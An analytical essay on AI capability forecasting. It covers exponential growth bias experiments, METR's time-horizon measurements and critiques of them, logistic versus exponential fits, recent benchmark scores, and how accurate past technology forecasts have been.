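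A commentary from an American think tank, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), objects to using such stories about AI. It mentions the chessboard and a similar puzzle about filling Lake Michigan, in which the amount of water added doubles every 18 months. After 60 years there is almost nothing in the lake, after 80 years there are 40 feet of water, and five years later the lake is full. Brookings calls these analogies misleading because exponential growth in a finite system cannot go on forever, and nothing guarantees that it will continue in AI even in the near future. (The commentary itself puts the last square at "over 18 quadrillion" grains. The correct number is about 9 quintillion, roughly 500 times as many.)

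The objection is right about the stories. The pond riddle provides both the doubling time and the size of the pond, which are the two things people argue about in AI. Such stories show what doubling does once you assume it, but they can't show that AI systems will keep improving in the same way.

The chessboard story also shows that exponential growth can stop, because the king doesn't have enough rice to fill the board. At about 25 milligrams a grain, a year of today's world rice harvest would run out on square 55, so a listener would be wrong to take the first fifty squares as proof that the last ten could be filled.

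But the objection does not show where growth in AI will stop. People can agree that it must stop somewhere and still disagree about 2028. To reject the prediction of a year-long horizon, a critic has to argue that seven more doublings are too many, which requires evidence about money, computing power, training data or methods. Brookings offers some evidence, arguing that by 2024 companies had found diminishing returns from training larger models on more data, and that newer methods had brought smaller gains, confined to fields such as mathematics and coding where a computer can check the answer. It concluded in July 2025 that language models showed no signs of the exponential improvement of 2022 and 2023.

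### Four hard benchmarks

Later results on difficult benchmarks help test that conclusion. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, publishes ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, and ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like worlds that come without instructions. Humanity's Last Exam contains about 2,500 questions by specialists in many academic subjects.

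| Benchmark | Launch | Best score around launch | Later score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Below 10% | 44% (February 2026) | Without web search or other tools |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Below 10% | 77% (February 2026) | Score verified by ARC Prize |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% (September 2026) | 50 problems at launch, 43 in the corrected set |
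| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) | Two different harnesses |

Google reported the two February scores when it released its model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both are probably out of date, since models have improved since then. The September scores are from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reports the FrontierMath results in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports the others in *ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

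Two of the rows need explanation. Epoch AI replaced the FrontierMath problems in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the collection. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the launch score on the rest would have been about 9% instead of 5%, so the corrections explain little of the rise. On ARC-AGI-3, the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. The model got the higher score using features that OpenAI had designed to manage its working memory. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, and it is still about 125 times the best score six months earlier.

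These percentages cannot grow exponentially for long, because they stop at 100. A benchmark score behaves more like a logistic curve. If most of a test's tasks would take a person between 4 and 32 hours, a system with a one-hour horizon fails nearly all of them, but after its horizon doubles six or seven times, it passes nearly all of them. Someone who watches only the score sees almost no change for a long time and then a sudden jump, although the underlying ability may have grown at the same rate throughout.

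The table therefore does not establish that AI ability is growing exponentially. It does count against the claim that progress had stalled in mid-2025, since Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in the same month that Brookings published its commentary. It does not rule out the narrower claim that the gains are confined to problems with checkable answers, because all four tests consist of such problems.

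### Experiments on exponential growth bias

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiment on exponential growth bias. They showed people series of yearly figures, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate the value five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir, 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct value, and two thirds gave less than a tenth.

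The participants seemed to notice that the series grew by a factor, but they used one that was far too small. In the model that Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted to the answers, people applied at most about a fifth of the true growth rate. Someone at the upper end of that range would add 22% a year instead of the actual 172%, and would end up at about 400.

In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), people underestimated exponential growth more when they saw more data points. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers, with 20 seconds for each problem. Students who saw seven numbers gave estimates about a third as high as those who saw three. The researchers suggest that people judge growth from the first few differences, which shrink when more points fill the same stretch. People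 who follow every new AI model, each a little better than the last, may underestimate progress for the same reason, though the experiment did not test that.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and criticises researchers for citing it uncritically for decades. One problem with such experiments is that many curves fit the same few numbers. Wagenaar and Timmers calculate that the simplest polynomial through the five figures above reaches 2,625 four years after the last figure, while the exponential reaches about 8,100. The experimenter, like the person who sets the pond riddle, has assumed exponential growth, but a participant who answers 2,600 may have correctly continued the series by another rule.

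The economists Levy and Tasoff avoided this difficulty in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016) by stating the growth rate. They recruited 569 adults from a representative American panel and paid them for accurate answers. In one question, participants had to say what fixed sum would equal $100 after it grew by 10% a period for 20 periods. The answer is $673. Someone who ignores compounding adds $10 twenty times and says $300. Participants had a week to answer and could use any tool.

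The researchers gave each person an accuracy score, α, from ten such questions. With interest rate i and T periods, the model says that a person expects one dollar to become

(1 + αi)ᵀ + (1 − α)iT

At α = 1 this is correct compound growth, and at α = 0 it is a straight line. A person halfway between would answer $365 to the question above. A third of the participants scored exactly 0, and only 4% were fully accurate. Scores did not correlate with age or education. Levy and Tasoff then showed 185 of them an interactive graph of the growth of $100, which made no difference to their answers. People who had used an online calculator did much better, perhaps because people who are good at such problems know when to use one.

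The same error appears to cost people money. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used two American surveys, from 1977 and 1983, that asked people to work out a loan's interest rate from its size and monthly repayments. For instance, someone who borrows $1,000 and repays $100 a month for a year may think the rate is 20%. It is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only at the start. About 98% of respondents guessed too low. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after the researchers adjusted for many other differences. Levy and Tasoff point out that the surveys used a single unpaid question and that the answers also depend on what people believe about typical interest rates. Using their own measure, they too found that fully accurate people had more savings, by 55–90%, than fully biased people with similar incomes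 and education. Neither study shows that the bias caused these differences.

The pandemic let psychologists study exponential growth that people cared about. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

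The other two studies tried to reduce the error. In one, half the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people imagine steady growth, whereas cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates followed the real curve more closely than the other participants' estimates, and they supported social distancing more. In the last study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. Half first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, so that each step was one doubling. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who made only the final estimate.

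This seems to contradict Wagenaar's work, in which extrapolating year by year did not help. His participants had to find the growth factor themselves and repeated their mistake at every step, while Lammers and colleagues supplied the factor, which may explain the difference. Other studies of epidemics also suggest that presentation matters. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports less bias when people see doubling times instead of daily growth rates. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 participants, predictions came closer to the target when the graph had a logarithmic scale.

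Better arithmetic would not have produced a good forecast in the spring of 2020, however. The United States had about 200,000 recorded cases at the end of March. If cases had kept doubling every three days, the total would have reached 6.4 million by mid-April. Growth had slowed, partly because people stayed at home, and the actual count was a little over 600,000. A correct extrapolation would have been about ten times too high, so somebody who underestimated exponential growth could have come closer by accident.

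### Does the bias explain scepticism about AI?

Some of the public plausibly doubt extreme predictions about AI because they misjudge compound growth. If a third of American adults treat it as a straight line even when they are paid to get it right, many will presumably do the same with a time horizon they read about in a newspaper. But none of these experiments involved AI, and they tested only whether people can extend a trend, which leaves open whether the trend will continue.

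Informed sceptics mostly dispute the second point. Brookings explains the doubling argument before rejecting it, and cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The survey report lists specific weaknesses, including long-term planning, memory and learning after training. Lammers and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that mathematical training does not make people immune to the bias. But a researcher who thinks a method lacks some necessary ability has not miscalculated compound growth.

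Researchers could easily test directly whether the bias causes the scepticism. They could measure people's accuracy on questions like Levy and Tasoff's, ask when they expect AI to do a month-long project, and lead a random half of them through the doublings one at a time. If the bias is the cause, the least accurate people should give the latest dates and move them most after the exercise. If sceptics simply expect the trend to break, they will do the sums correctly and keep their dates.

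Until someone runs such a study, the diagnosis is convenient but not very informative. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% to 91% of the participants who estimated case numbers believed that other people would guess too low, but their own estimates were still biased. Believers in fast AI progress can make the same mistake about its costs. Suppose every doubling of the time horizon required three times as much spending on computing power. The seven doublings needed to reach a working year would then multiply spending by 3⁷, or 2,187. Anyone who pictured that increase as a straight line would expect the trend to continue after it had become unaffordable.

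## Is AI capability growing exponentially, and would we see the trend ending?

Counting doublings gives a useful date only if the time horizon has been growing by a constant factor and continues to. Researchers dispute both points, and several of their objections concern a single step in METR's procedure.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. When several people succeed at a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times,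 so times of 2 and 8 hours give a task length of 4 hours. When nobody has succeeded or tried, a researcher estimates the length.

An AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. From these results METR fits a logistic curve for each system. The formula in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

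where p is the chance of success and t is the task length. METR looks for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the system has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, 67% on a 30-minute task and 20% on a 4-hour task. Its horizon at 80% success is then a quarter of its horizon at 50%. In METR's original data the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

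A 50% success rate mostly reflects differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The first line, for models from 2019 to early 2025, gave a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240). METR trusts the slope more than any single horizon. If the long tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too high, but the line will move up without becoming steeper.

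Critics object most to the first step. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks, which a program can score and which don't involve interacting with anyone else. In METR's own checks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to make a set of real repairs to METR's code, so the choice of people matters a lot. METR also rated its tasks for 16 kinds of messiness. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the set.

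### From minutes to a working week

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. The first five rows of this table come from those measurements.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
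| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The January figures for recent models are somewhat too high. METR (2026) explained in March that its software had mistakenly penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve a little too flat. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong system's horizon, so flattening the curve through those results moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Correcting the mistake reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. At most, this would lower Opus 4.5's horizon from 5 hours 20 minutes to 4 hours 16 minutes, a small change compared with its interval.

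Other choices affect the estimated horizon more. On METR's unpublished tasks alone, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 12 hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR suspects that the difference comes from a handful of optimisation problems at which this model is unusually good. When METR treated Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

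The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR has timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it thinks 80% of its length estimates are within a factor of four of the truth. Correcting for this noise might lower the best systems' horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes a warning to readers from METR's David Rein, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6 had twice the time horizon of the previous leader, released two months earlier. Lee thought this could be a real acceleration or a statistical accident, since the model had solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had little basis for setting an upper limit on its time horizon.

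METR needed longer tasks, and it published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include much longer and some open-ended ones, and growth on some abilities is still exponential. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures attributed to The Information that put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. These second-hand figures agree fairly well with the earlier ones. An increase from 12 hours in February to 40 in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about four months per doubling, although the two measurements used different tasks.

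### Six doubling times

METR has published several doubling times, and they imply very different rates of growth.

| Models | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| 2019 to late 2025 | New, with original figures for the oldest models | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | New | 131 days | 6.9 times |
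| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | New | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth is faster in the more recent period with either set of tasks. But the new tasks also give faster growth than the old ones over the same period, with mostly the same models. Switching to the new tasks lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper even though the models themselves didn't change. The doubling time therefore depends on which tasks METR chose, as well as on progress in AI.

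A faster recent trend may also have a temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, attributes the faster trend to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Companies could increase their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of the total. The post predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once it is a large part. The doubling time of 3.6 months in the November reports, about 110 days, falls between the 89 and 131 days METR gave in January, so it doesn't settle whether the faster trend is temporary.

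### A logistic curve through the same measurements

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the evidence supports a coming plateau about as well as it supports exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's original horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

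They do not give the ceiling, but it has to be twice the curve's height at the inflection point. METR's original horizons were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the curve must have been at roughly 100 minutes in early June. That implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out a few days after the last model in their data, and its horizon on the same original tasks was 289 minutes, but the interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes was too wide to refute the curve. Later models have figures only for newer tasks, which tend to give strong models longer horizons. Raising the ceiling by 55%, the largest increase METR reported for any model, puts it at about 310 minutes. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is more than twice this adjusted ceiling, and a working week is nearly eight times the ceiling. Even the 7 hours 11 minutes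 for unpublished tasks is well above it.

Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. They said they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. The later measurements rule out their curve, but their general warning doesn't depend on that curve being right.

The inflection point came out so early largely because they fitted the curve to raw minutes, whereas METR fits to logarithms. Both methods minimize squared error, but with logarithms an error is measured as a ratio, and with raw minutes as a difference. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. If a curve gives it 200 seconds, it is wrong by a factor of 100, but the error is only 3.3 minutes, or 11 when squared. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes, so an error of 10% is 17 minutes, or about 300 when squared. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely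 on the latest models.

A logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes and an inflection point on 6 June 2025 illustrates the effect. It passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 56 minutes and gives GPT-4 a horizon of about six seconds. METR originally measured GPT-4's horizon at 5.4 minutes, so the curve is too low by a factor of about fifty, but the difference is only about five minutes.

The uncertainty in the measurements is another reason to fit the trend on a log scale. Ordinary least squares assumes that every point is equally reliable, which is nearly true on that scale. METR's original intervals ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and from 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5, each roughly a factor of two in either direction. In minutes, GPT-5's interval is 27 times as wide, so the assumption fails badly.

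A forecaster can leave out the early models and still work in logarithms if, as a defender of the logistic curve could argue, GPT-2 has little to do with what happens in 2026. The recent models then rise faster than the long-run trend, whereas a plateau would make them rise more slowly.

Ge and colleagues have a second model, which explains why growth might look exponential and still end. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies that each follow a logistic curve:

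horizon = a × base × (1 + c × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do after ordinary training. "Reasoning" is the ability to work through a problem in writing before answering. Companies began to train this ability directly in 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1. In the fit, base reached its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to reach its own in June 2026.

A product of logistic curves can look exponential for a long time. Suppose four technologies each double the horizon every year until they mature. Together they multiply it by 16 a year. As they level off one by one, the yearly factor falls to 8, 4 and 2, and then growth stops. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for technologies with evenly spaced inflection points. In this example, the slowdown would be visible well before growth stopped, because the doubling time would lengthen from three months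 to four, six and then twelve. METR's doubling time has shortened since 2023, which the model can explain only if a new technology joined the others, as reasoning did.

Kurzweil assumes that the next S-curve will arrive in time. Ge and colleagues rightly leave that question to people who know the technology, because past horizons can't show whether someone will make another discovery as useful as reasoning.

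Their second model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026 and then diverge, but actual horizons grew faster than both. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 3 hours 34 minutes would give a horizon of between ten and eleven hours in July 2026, and Opus 4.6 passed that in February. Something similar happened with a different measure, the length of task that models can do without writing out any reasoning. Researchers who extrapolated from data up to April 2026 expected this to reach about 30 minutes at the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up from September, estimates that GPT-6 Astra is probably already at 15 to 40 minutes.

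### Hours, points and percentages

Drawing time horizons on a logarithmic scale makes every doubling look like the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether each doubling does represent equal progress, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how able each pupil is from the pupils' right and wrong answers. They could then compare each task's estimated difficulty with the time people need to complete it.

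METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve instead, and found it close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises. In this collection, a 20-minute task is barely harder for an AI system than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did, on all twelve measures they tried.

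The flat stretch mainly affects models from the GPT-4 period, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the corrected horizons are outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems the two methods nearly agree, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential pattern. They also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's figures almost perfectly.

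That match helps to explain why the Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a straight line while time horizons grow exponentially. The index also uses item response theory, but it leaves ability in points. METR's formula shows how the two kinds of number are related. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β, and taking logarithms gives

log odds = β log h − β log t

The first term on the right depends on the AI system and the second on the task, so the first term can serve as a measure of ability. If h doubles every four months, log h rises by the same amount each time, and ability rises in a straight line. Epoch AI's steady 14 points a year is therefore what one might expect if the horizon is growing exponentially.

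The table shows one system on a single 8-hour task as it improves, with β equal to 1. Each point of ability doubles the odds of success.

| Time horizon | Ability in points | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | −3 | 11% |
| 2 hours | −2 | 20% |
| 4 hours | −1 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 67% |
| 32 hours | 2 | 80% |
| 64 hours | 3 | 89% |

The first column grows exponentially and the second linearly, while the third follows an S-curve, although all of them describe the same progress.

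Confusing the table's columns can lead to startling claims. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) start from a seven-month doubling time and conclude that AI systems will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. Ten doublings would make the tasks about 1,000 times as long, but no column gives the true increase in capability. In the table, a system with a horizon 64 times as long is only eight times as likely to finish the 8-hour task and has six more points of ability.

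Hours are still a good unit for some purposes, because employers pay for them and everyone knows how long a working month is. Points let us combine subjects in which nobody has timed people. Converting correctly between the two doesn't change the date of a milestone or hide a change of pace. If ability begins to rise faster, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports for Anthropic's own version of the index, the doubling time in hours should get shorter too.

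### How far away could an invisible ceiling be?

It is possible to work out exactly how far a logistic curve has fallen below the exponential it first resembles. Call the height of that exponential E, the height of the logistic curve x and the ceiling L. The formula for logistic growth then takes a simple form:

1/x = 1/E + 1/L

Multiplying both sides by x gives 1 = x/E + x/L, and rearranging gives

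(E − x) / E = x / L

The left-hand side is the fraction by which the logistic curve has fallen below the exponential, and the right-hand side is the fraction of the ceiling already reached. The two are always equal, so a quantity at 10% of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential.

Suppose the horizon originally doubled every four months. The table shows how much evidence of a ceiling there would be at each stage.

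| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from exponential | Delay so far | Doubling time at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.6 months | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 25% | 1.7 months | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 50% | 4 months | 8 months |
| 75% | 75% | 8 months | 16 months |
| 90% | 90% | 13 months | 40 months |

The lower end of METR's interval is 45% below the central estimate for GPT-5 and 58% below it for Opus 4.6. With intervals this wide, a single measurement could not reveal a ceiling on the time horizon, even if the horizon had already reached nearly half of that ceiling.

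Several measurements together are more informative, since errors that affect every model equally do not change the slope. But measuring the doubling time takes a series of models, and the average over that series includes earlier, faster growth. If the horizon is at half its ceiling today, it was at 11% a year ago and has grown 4.5-fold since. A doubling time calculated from the past year would be 5.5 months instead of 4. The choice of tasks and starting year has changed METR's estimates by more than that, so many people would attribute the difference to noise. Yet only one doubling would remain, and the horizon would get closer and closer to completing it without ever doing so.

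By the same reasoning, if researchers could be sure that the average doubling time over the past year was no more than 20% longer than before, a horizon following a logistic curve could have reached at most about a third of its ceiling. The measurements would barely fit a ceiling three times the present horizon, but they would also fit one fifty times the present horizon. If the present horizon is 40 hours, the ceiling could be 120 hours, which is less than a working month, or 2,000 hours, which is a working year. Forecasters can't tell from METR's trend alone which is closer to the truth. To narrow the range, they usually study what the growth needs, such as computing power, electricity and data.

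METR cites the lack of any slowdown as a reason to prefer an exponential to a logistic curve. This is a fair reason to reject low ceilings, and each further doubling rules out a few more, as happened with the three-hour ceiling. It is much weaker evidence against ceilings several doublings away, especially if growth follows one of Sandberg and colleagues' curves, which show no sign of slowing until they reach half the ceiling.

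The measurements could also falsely suggest a slowdown or hide a real one. METR's earlier tasks took at most about 30 hours, so a model that could do much longer work would have scored barely higher than one that could not. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, follows METR's rule and omits models with horizons above 16 hours from its trend fit. This avoids unreliable numbers, but the resulting trend cannot show whether growth continued above 16 hours.

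The problem that Nguyen and Fithian found with tasks of 2 to 30 minutes also arises with longer ones. They point out that nobody knows how difficulty increases with the time a task takes a human, beyond the range of the present tasks. If 100-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 40-hour tasks, the horizon will jump even though the systems have improved only a little. The horizon will seem to stall if difficulty rises steeply there, even while ability keeps rising at its usual rate. Plotting ability alongside the horizon would help to distinguish these cases from a real change in the rate of progress.

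Progress may also end at different times in different kinds of work. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses evidence from real research tasks inside OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, the length of such tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. This evidence covers only four months at one company. But slow growth on such tasks could continue for years without changing the trend on METR's chart, as long as most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check.

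## How accurate have past predictions of technology been?

METR's measurements go back only to 2019, but people have been predicting technology for well over a century, and many of their deadlines have passed. The most famous predictions are a poor guide to the rest, because people remember spectacular mistakes and forget ordinary ones. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* describes predictions that failed, such as underwater cities and commuting by helicopter, and technologies that succeeded beyond the hopes of some of their own inventors, such as computers and mobile phones. Sceptics about AI can cite the failures and believers the unexpected successes, but these examples don't show how often predictions come true.

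Lists of successful predictions have the same fault. The Marginalian's *Why Science-Fiction Writers Are So Good at Predicting the Future* (2014) credits such writers with "a formidable track record", citing Isaac Asimov's prediction of online education and Arthur C. Clarke's of something like the iPad, among others. Asimov himself claimed no such gift. A Big Issue article retells his anecdote about "Everest", a story in which he predicted that no climber would reach the summit, and which was published seven months after Hillary and Tenzing had done so.

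In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke divided the mistakes of doubters into two kinds. One is a failure of nerve, in which someone has all the facts but refuses to accept the conclusion they support. One of his examples is the chemist A. W. Bickerton, who argued in 1926 that nobody could shoot anything to the Moon. Bickerton reasoned that a gram of matter needs about 15,180 calories to escape from the Earth and a gram of nitroglycerine releases fewer than 1,500, so the explosive couldn't lift even itself. His numbers were right, but a rocket burns most of its fuel early and leaves the exhaust behind, so the energy of many grams of fuel can go into one gram of cargo. Tsiolkovsky had published an equation that allows for this 23 years before Bickerton made his argument.

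In a failure of imagination, the decisive facts are still unknown. The philosopher Auguste Comte declared in 1835 that people would never learn what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element emits and absorbs its own set of colours, so astronomers can identify the elements in a star from its light. Clarke also counted Rutherford's remark about atomic "moonshine" as a failure of imagination.

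A careful reader could have caught Bickerton's mistake at the time, but nobody in 1835 could have told Comte what he was missing. Both men were too skeptical. Clarke made the opposite mistake in 1949, when he expected "robot explorers dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. By then two American landers had operated on Mars, but neither could move from its landing site.

### Scoring whole lists

A fairer test scores every prediction in a set. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of one hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each item from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the items had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate.

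About 80% of the predictions about computers and communication were right, while none of the other eight fields did better than 50%. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers, and their worst to human hibernation (which was on the list twice), mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence.

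Albright thinks predictions about computing did well because computing's capabilities were already rising steadily in 1967 and its costs were falling. But other fields had similar trends. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) writes that anyone in 1966 who had projected the historic pace of change in transport, materials and drugs would have expected far more progress than occurred. Electronics was the only field where they would have expected too little.

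Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. They rated the 25 "less likely" innovations on a second list as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the hundred innovations on the first list a higher probability than that. If so, at least 83 should have happened, but only about 45 did. He admits a milder reading is possible but thinks they were overconfident on that reading too.

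In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) applied a stricter test to about 300 forecasts, because they required events to happen at roughly the right time. A forecast succeeded if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though the rule allows a larger error for longer forecasts. A prediction for twenty years ahead can be six years out, while one for two years ahead can be only seven months out.

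The researchers looked at nine attributes of each forecast, and only its method and how far ahead it looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when. Events came early as often as they came late, but this finding doesn't rule out a bias toward optimism. It leaves out the most overoptimistic forecasts, because nobody can measure the delay of something that still hasn't happened. A follow-up study checked 1,055 forecasts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that short-term forecasts and those based on numerical trends did better there as well.

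Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a much more positive conclusion about military forecasts in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 predictions for about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A prediction scored 1 if, by 2020, the technology existed anywhere in the world as a fully tested system, a commercial product or an experimental system in use. The average score was 0.76. Predictions about sensing, communications and other uses of information averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

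Most of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the different scoring rules. Suppose somebody predicted in 1995 that a certain drone would exist in 2020, and an army had one in 2001. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the drone came 19 years early, and they allow an error of only 30% of the 25-year forecast, or 7.5 years. The first rule suits an army that wants to know what it may face by 2020, while the second suits an investor who could go bankrupt if a technology arrives later than predicted.

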